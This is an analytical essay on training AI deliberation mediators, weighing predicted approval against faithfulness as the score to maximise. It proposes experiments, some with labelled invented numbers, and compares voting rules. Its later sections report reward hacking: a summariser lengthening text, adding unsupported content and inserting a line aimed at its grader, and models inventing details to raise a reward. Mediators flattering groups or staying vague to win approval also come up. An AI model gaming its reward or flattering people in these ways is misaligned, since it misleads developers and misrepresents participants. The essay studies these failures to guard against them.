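The closest evidence comes from Stray and colleagues, who found that people approved less of balanced answers than of answers arguing for their own side, even though the balanced answers gave their side a full paragraph. Agora's results fit this pattern. Students with profiles acknowledged competing concerns far more often than students without profiles, but had about the same predicted support. However, GPT-4.1 predicted that support, and Stray and colleagues' answers did not draw on anything the participants had written. Neither study shows a person rejecting a correct report of their own objection.

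People's ratings of opinion summaries in DeliberationBank could show how common a similar reaction is. Someone could count the people who rated a summary 4 or 5 out of 5 for representation but only 1 or 2 for approval. The count would probably miss some cases, because Zhu and colleagues asked about approval for use in policymaking.

People sometimes endorse texts that record their dissent, as governments did at the G20 summit in Bali. Whether they do probably depends on the alternative. P5 might rate statement B poorly beside a statement that opposes the closure, but welcome it if the other option were "We all support the closure". Researchers who want to detect this effect should record which statements participants had already seen when they gave a rating.

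### An experiment to measure the gap

DeliberationBank is the closest existing design to a direct measurement, but its raters' opinions had not gone into the summaries, and the researchers did not deliberately make some summaries more accurate or more appealing than others. An experiment could do both:

1. Participants in groups of five write their opinions on four questions and mark the reason that matters most to them.
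2. For each group and question, editors write a report of who holds which view and why. They then make a second version that keeps every member's verdict but replaces each marked reason with one that nobody in the group gave.
3. The editors write each version in two styles, one plain and one warm. The warm style is more fluent and praises the care that members took, without adding any claims about their views.
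4. One set of outside readers compares the four texts with the opinions and scores their faithfulness to each member. Another set, who haven't seen the opinions, rates how appealing the texts are. If the warm style changes the faithfulness scores, or the false reasons change the appeal ratings, the editors try again.
5. Each participant reads one text per question and gets a different kind each time. They rate their approval and, on a separate page, how accurately the text conveys what they wrote. The order of the two pages is random.

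Spreading the four kinds of text over four questions means that participants never see two versions of the same report, which would give the experiment away. These invented averages, on a seven-point scale, show how to read the results:

| Text | Approval | Rating of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True reasons, warm style | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| True reasons, plain style | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| False reasons, warm style | 5.3 | 4.3 |
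| False reasons, plain style | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The effect of faithfulness on approval is the average difference between true and false reasons in the same style: ((5.6 − 5.3) + (4.4 − 4.1)) / 2, or 0.3. The effect of the warm style on approval is 1.2, four times as large. For accuracy ratings, the effects are 1.2 for faithfulness and 0.6 for style. With these numbers, approval would be a very poor measure of whether a text was accurate. Participants' own accuracy ratings would be a much better one, but a warm style would still inflate them.

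The experiment could be much smaller than the Habermas Machine project, which had more than 5,000 participants. If each participant's difference in approval between true and false texts has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 points requires (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.3)², or 196, people. Members of a group would read texts about the same discussion, so their ratings would probably be correlated. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the number needed by 40% to about 275, or 55 groups of five.

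Small additions to the study would test the mechanisms separately. A fifth version that gives no reasons would test the effect of vagueness. Comparing the majority and minority on each question would show whether people give lower ratings to accurate reports that put them in a minority. Adding a joint position, and asking participants what it leaves out before they rate it, would help identify the effect of compromise.

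To find out whether participants changed their minds, researchers would need to ask for their opinions again immediately afterwards and some weeks later. They should do this only with groups that read true reasons. They need to tell the other groups, before they go home, which reasons the editors invented, since participants might otherwise come to believe those reasons.

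## Which score should govern training?

Anyone who trains a mediator has to pick a score for it to maximise, although nobody has yet measured how far approval and faithfulness diverge in real groups. The Habermas Machine was trained to maximise predicted approval. A developer could instead use a measure of faithfulness, such as a coverage check, or combine the two.

### The case for approval

People have authority over what others say in their name. If all five members of a group read and adopt a statement, an outsider who complains that it omits P4's worry about the shops seems to be overruling P4. P4 may have decided that the worry wasn't worth holding up an agreement. Compromise depends on people being free to make such decisions, and it often requires ideas that nobody wrote down at the start. In the invented dispute over closing a city centre to cars, nobody had proposed an exemption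 for disabled drivers, and a mediator rewarded only for reporting opinions would have no reason to suggest one.

The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding project described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* relied on approval as its final safeguard. Participants wrote responses and voted on each other's. An algorithm picked out responses with support on all sides, and GPT-4 turned these into polished statements. Because the organisers expected that both the AI and the human experts might introduce errors, they had all participants vote on the finished statements, with no AI involved in the count. About 120 people took part in the joint phase, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Every statement won at least 84% agreement in each group.

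The vote is a good safeguard against claiming agreement that doesn't exist. If GPT-4 had distorted a response into something one side rejected, the vote would probably have exposed it. But the vote couldn't show what the statements had left out. The project also checked faithfulness before the vote. Language experts compared each statement with the responses behind it, and reviewers from all sides had to accept the wording.

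The peacebuilders exercised their authority by voting on a finished text. A mediator trained on predicted approval instead learns from a model's guesses about how people would vote on many thousands of drafts that no participant will see. The participants' authority is a strong reason to hold a vote at the end, but a much weaker reason to train on predicted votes, because the participants don't make those predictions.

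There is still a practical reason to use approval in training. Predicting what people will accept helps the mediator avoid offering only statements that everybody will reject, which would make a final vote of little use.

### The case for faithfulness

A mediator can raise P4's approval by writing a statement that is closer to P4's view, changes P4's view, flatters the group, or leaves out whatever P4 might object to. An approval score counts all of these equally. The evidence in earlier sections that mediators' statements benefit from vagueness or flattery is mostly indirect, but training on approval rewards such methods even if the developers never intended them.

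The peacebuilding project's organisers acknowledge part of this problem. They write that people on different sides agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones, so selecting by agreement alone may favour statements too general to be useful. Of the project's five messages to residents of the region, the one demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest agreement in its least favourable group, at 84%, but participants ranked it second or third, depending on the method of counting. A call for a regional coalition against violence and extremism ranked last, yet a system that maximised agreement would have preferred it to that demand, because it had 92% agreement on the same measure.

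Other critics object to consensus as a goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's design "overemphasises the desirability of agreement" and reduces people's part in deliberation to producing and rating opinions. In *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine only finds compromise wording and leaves the underlying tensions in place, which would create "the illusion of consensus". Alessandro Volpe (as summarised by Zaghouani) points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

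None of these critics measured whether the machine's statements hid disagreement, so their work is a reason to check, not evidence that it happens. Faithful statements wouldn't satisfy all of them either. Sætra wants people to meet, argue and come to respect each other, and they could receive a perfectly accurate report from a machine without doing any of that. The critics are most persuasive on the narrower point that, if agreement is the target, a text that records a real disagreement counts as a failure, however useful it would be to the people making the decision.

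### Why faithfulness isn't enough

The easiest way to get full coverage is to paste in everyone's opinion. Five opinions of 65 words each would make a 325-word statement that included everyone and misquoted no one, but it would bring the group no closer to agreement. A length limit rules out pasting, but a mediator trained only on faithfulness would still tend to write an orderly list of disagreements. That may be what a city council needs from five residents, but a list from 200 would be long and hard to use, and it wouldn't identify anything they could do together.

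Training on faithfulness also gives authority to whoever does the scoring, because they decide how to split an opinion into claims, which claims matter most and how serious an omission is. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure for finding it. Any synthesis of opinions therefore depends on its designers' choices, which they should make explicit. Revel and Pénigaud recommend treating the results as guidance for the group rather than as binding decisions.

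This argument is weaker against a check on one participant. P4 held this opinion before anyone chose a procedure, and a statement that reverses it is wrong under any reasonable scoring scheme. The designers have much more discretion over how to score omissions, since every short statement omits something.

Zaghouani's untested blueprint tries to share that discretion. It scores a statement as

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

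where diversity measures how well the statement represents minority views and erasure measures how much it neglects important critiques. Facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree limits on the four weights before the discussion began. Participants could then challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round, and would vote on the final text. In one invented example, 12 of 200 people discussing transport want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were the core of their argument, and one of them successfully challenges the clause. An approval score might never have revealed the problem, because few people object to inclusive design.

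### Six rules for choosing a statement

The invented dispute over cars shows how much the rule for combining the scores matters. Statement A is the vague one about a clean, safe centre, B reports both sides with their reasons, and C supports the closure with exemptions. The first two rows of the table give their mean scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.76 | A |
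| Faithfulness alone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | B |
| Equal weights | (0.84 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.52 | (0.62 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.76 | (0.76 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.73 | B |
| 70% approval, 30% faithfulness | 0.588 + 0.060 = 0.648 | 0.434 + 0.270 = 0.704 | 0.532 + 0.210 = 0.742 | C |
| Highest approval, if mean faithfulness is at least 0.6 | Excluded (0.20) | 0.62 | 0.76 | C |
| Highest approval, if every participant's faithfulness is at least 0.5 | Excluded (0.2 for everyone) | 0.62 | Excluded (0.4 for P4) | B |

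With weighted scores, the choice changes at two points. Let *w* be the weight on approval. B and C tie when

0.62w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.76w + 0.70(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.20 / 0.34, or about 0.59. The same calculation for C and A gives 0.50 / 0.58, or about 0.86. So B wins if approval gets less than 59% of the weight, C wins between 59% and 86%, and A wins above that. It would be hard to defend a weight of 55% over one of 65% on principle, yet they select different statements.

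Weights also let popularity make up for inaccuracy. At 70%, C wins because other people like it enough, even though it presents P4 as a supporter of the closure. A minimum score for each participant prevents this, and seems closer to what people mean when they say a statement shouldn't misrepresent anybody. But a minimum depends heavily on single measurements. If the outside reader had scored C 0.5 for P4 instead of 0.4, C would have qualified and won.

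A developer can build a minimum into training as a penalty. Suppose the reward is mean approval minus λ times the total amount by which participants fall below 0.5. C's total shortfall is 0.1, all of it P4's, so its reward is 0.76 − 0.1λ. B has no shortfall and keeps its 0.62. B therefore beats C only if λ is greater than 1.4, and a smaller λ is too weak to enforce the minimum.

In a divided group, a strict minimum score for every member will exclude almost any sentence that begins "We support". That seems right if the sentence is a claim about what members think, but it would be a pity if the rule also stopped the mediator from suggesting C as a compromise. The mediator could instead write two texts. The first would report the members' positions, and the developer would train the mediator to write it faithfully. The second would be a proposal, worded as one ("Could you all accept closing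 the centre, with exemptions for…?"), and for this the developer would train the mediator mainly on approval. A proposal doesn't attribute a view to anyone until they accept it, so showing it to P4 doesn't misrepresent P4's view.

The proposal would still need protection against vagueness, since "Could you all accept a clean, safe centre?" would win easily. The peacebuilding project's organisers suggest developing an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is and combining it with agreement. That seems sensible, though the measure would be imperfect and a mediator could learn to exploit it.

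### What happens when a mediator optimises an imperfect score

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with true faithfulness, and a mediator writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, that draft will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average in score but only 0.5 × 1.77, or 0.88, in faithfulness. The rest of the apparent gain is error, because picking the top score favors drafts whose scores are too high for their faithfulness.

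Choosing among drafts in this way is still worthwhile, since the winner is better than average. Training is riskier because it changes the drafts. The correlation of 0.5 held for the kind of text the mediator wrote before training. If the mediator produces a kind of text that the score overrates, training will make it produce more, and the correlation may no longer hold.

Something like this happened at LinkedIn. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to summarise the site's data about a member, including their profile and job searches. A larger model then read the summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job. The small model received a reward when the prediction was right, which was meant to make its summaries keep whatever mattered about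 the member.

The model first learned to write longer and longer summaries, since a longer text is more likely to contain something that helps the prediction. Asking for two or three sentences slowed this down, and penalising anything over 150 tokens stopped it. The model also began adding extra paragraphs, such as lists of jobs the member might like, which the member's data didn't always support well. The researchers penalised those too.

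They also compared a reward that depended only on whether the prediction was right with one that gave more reward the more confident a right prediction was. The confidence-based reward produced summaries that focused on members' recent activity at the expense of other information. One included a line aimed at the predictor, "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high". Rewards rose during training under both versions, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. A separate language-model judge, whose scores human annotators verified, rated the accuracy of the summaries at 84.7% with the confidence-based reward and 89.5% with the simpler one. It rated their conciseness at 75% and 94%, respectively.

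The judge's coverage scores were almost the same, at 80.1% and 80.7%. They measured the share of information sources that a summary reflected, and a summary can mention every source while giving most of its space to one. A mediator trained on coverage could likewise give P5 half a sentence on disability in a page about shops.

The second study is Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, which concerns running summaries that a model updates as it reads. In one task, the model kept notes on a simulated user's goals and preferences during a conversation. In another, it summarised a scientific paper one piece at a time. The full method used three rewards. The "task" reward was for being useful, for instance by helping another model answer questions about the paper. "Sufficiency" was for containing the information needed to predict the right answers or the user's true state. "Consistency"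 was for being supported by the previous summary and the latest text. GPT-4.1 then split the final summaries into claims and counted those that contradicted the source:

| Rewards used in training | Contradicted claims, conversations | Contradicted claims, papers |
|---|---|---|
| Task, sufficiency and consistency | 4.27% | 1.06% |
| Task and sufficiency | 6.48% | 0.56% |
| Sufficiency and consistency | 10.53% | 0.78% |
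| Task only | 7.04% | 0.65% |
| No training | 11.04% | 0.50% |

In conversations, dropping the consistency reward raised the share of contradicted claims by about half. Jeong and colleagues had predicted this. A model rewarded for sufficiency can score well by inventing plausible details that fit the answer. Training on sufficiency and consistency without the task reward was hardly better than no training, even though both sound like rewards for fidelity.

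A developer can't assume that a reward which reduced errors on one kind of text will do so on another. On scientific papers, the model trained with the full set of rewards produced the most contradictions, at about twice the rate of the untrained model, though the rate was low in every case. Its summaries also contained many more claims that the paper supported (54 on average, compared with 33).

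Jeong and colleagues also explain a weakness in coverage rewards, such as scoring a summary by how easily a reader could reconstruct the source from it. Adding an invented sentence to several true ones needn't make the source harder to reconstruct, so such a reward may not penalize the invention. They therefore scored in the other direction, by how much more probable each word of the summary became once the model was given the source. For the same reason, a coverage check used in training has to run in both directions, as the one for P4 did.

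### Generating statements by likelihood

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a way to build representation into the writing itself. For each participant, the researchers give a language model the question and that person's opinion, and tell it to write in line with that view. The model can then estimate how likely it would be to write any given statement. If the statement has *L* tokens, and the model for participant *i* gives each token *t* the probability pᵢ(t), the participant's perplexity is

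PPLᵢ = exp(−(1/L) Σ log pᵢ(t))

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A statement of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, because their geometric mean is 0.25. A low perplexity given a participant's opinion means that somebody with that opinion might well have written the statement. The method scores a statement by its perplexity for the participant it fits worst.

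The mediator builds the statement one token at a time. One version uses beam search. It keeps the four best partial statements, extends each with likely next tokens, and keeps the four results that score best for the worst-off participant. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the statements had an average worst-case perplexity of 2.87 (lower is better). Picking the best of four ordinary drafts by the same score gave 6.35, and the Habermas Machine's original statements scored 15.69.

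That comparison favours beam search, which was optimising the same score used to judge it. Llama 3.1 also wrote the beam search statements and calculated the perplexities, whereas Chinchilla had written the Habermas Machine's statements. The researchers suggest this may partly explain the large gap. They tested the score against people's ratings using the opinions on abortion of 42 participants, who had each rated five statements. The correlation rose as the model was given more of a participant's opinion, but they call it "still somewhat low" even with the full text.

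A more basic worry is that likelihood rewards predictable wording. The researchers ran the method once on the opinions of 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Beam search scored 3.29 with a statement that called for better housing, transport and roads, and a welcoming community for everyone. A version of the Habermas Machine scored 14.08 with a statement that mentioned traffic cameras, arts education, renters' rights and support for refugees. The second statement seems to have scored worse because it includes more that only some residents would have asked for. Statement A might also do well on this measure, because almost anybody could have written it.

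Subtracting a baseline should help. A developer could calculate the log probability of each token with the participant's opinion in the prompt and again with the opinion left blank, then reward only the difference. If "community" has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, its reward is log(0.5 / 0.5), or 0. If "wheelchair" has a probability of 0.02 with P5's opinion and 0.001 without it, its reward is log 20, or about 3. Jeong and colleagues use this kind of subtraction in their rewards. The study that applied beam search to consensus statements used a similar subtraction to check that its prompts affected the right words, but not to choose statements. Nobody seems to have tried it on a mediator, and it might encourage the mediator to include distinctive words without reporting what people said about them.

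### Giving minorities a veto

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose changing how a group chooses among statements. They object to the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, because it can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. In the machine's experiments, minorities had a fair amount of influence on average, but the rule doesn't guarantee them that influence in any particular group.

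Their alternative uses the proportional veto core, an idea from voting theory. A share *s* of the group can block a statement if all of them prefer more than 1 − *s* of the possible statements to it. So 30% of participants can block a statement that they all rank below more than 70% of the alternatives. A larger group can block a statement by preferring fewer alternatives to it. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

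Chooi and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If people regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority enjoys the insult, the Schulze method selects it. Under the veto rule, a minority of 10% can block the insult because its members prefer 99% of the statements to it.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so participants can't rank them all. The researchers' procedure samples some statements and some participants, and asks people which statement in a set they like least. It allows a small margin of error, ε, in the blocking rule. Halving ε requires roughly four times as many statements and answers, and the researchers proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. In their experiments, the procedure reliably found statements close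 to the core, while the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from it. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so how much difference the rule would make to real groups is still unknown.

The guarantee concerns preferences, and it can work against faithfulness. Treat A, B and C as the only possible statements and rank them by each participant's approval:

- P4 and P5 both prefer A and C to B. They are 40% of the group, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the statements, and two out of three is 67%. They can block B.
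- P1, P2, P4 and P5 prefer A to C. They are 80% of the group and need more than 20%, and one out of three is 33%. They can block C.
- Only P3 prefers another statement to A. One person in five would need more than 80% of the statements, so nobody can block A.

The veto core contains only A, the vague statement. P4 and P5 can use their veto power to block the one text that reports their objections. If we rank the statements by faithfulness instead of approval, the same rule selects B. A better voting rule protects minorities from statements they dislike, but whether it also protects them from being misreported depends on the score.

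The paper that adapted beam search for consensus statements also proposes a lottery over statements that gives minorities a guarantee. The lottery maximises the product of participants' expected benefits, so no group could make all its members better off by controlling only its proportional share of the probability. If three people value only one statement and two value only another, the first has a 60% chance of being chosen and the second 40%. This may share influence fairly, but the chosen statement will still represent only one side.

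### Keeping one score out of training

Since training can exploit any score, a developer should keep at least one out of training and use it only as an audit. The beam-search paper contains an informal example. In a second set of experiments, Gemma 2 wrote the statements and calculated the perplexities. The researchers then scored the results again with Llama 3.1. They also had GPT-4.1 rank the statements from six methods for each participant, and recorded the worst rank that any participant gave. Lower is better in every column:

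| Method | Gemma perplexity | Llama perplexity | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking three tokens ahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Version of the Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search scores clearly higher than taking the best of five drafts under Gemma, clearly lower under Llama, and about the same under GPT-4.1. The Habermas Machine does very poorly under Gemma but has only a small deficit under GPT-4.1, where it scores slightly higher than the look-ahead method. The results cover only five questions, so small differences mean little, but a developer who looked only at Gemma's scores would have overestimated beam search.

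The two audits sometimes disagree. Llama's judgments show almost no difference between the best of 5 drafts and the best of 50, while GPT-4.1's strongly favor the best of 50. It therefore helps to audit with a different kind of measure from the training score. Two language models may miss the same problems, and Zaghouani recommends human raters for judging whether a text represents people fairly.

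If a developer trains a mediator on predicted approval and automatic coverage checks, the audit could be a recognition test with real participants, or human readers could carefully compare the statements with participants' opinions. Even a small audit can catch serious errors. If 5% of statements reverse somebody's position, readers who check 60 statements have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), provided they recognise it. The participants' final vote can serve as a second audit without extra work, because it measures the approval that the training score was meant to predict.

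An audit loses its value if developers keep adjusting the mediator until it passes. If they build ten equally faithful versions and release the one with the best audit score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, through luck alone. They can avoid this by auditing the chosen version again with new groups whose opinions and answers played no part in the choice. If predicted approval has risen since the previous version but faithfulness in the new groups has fallen, the mediator is probably pleasing people without representing them, and the developers should go back to that earlier version.
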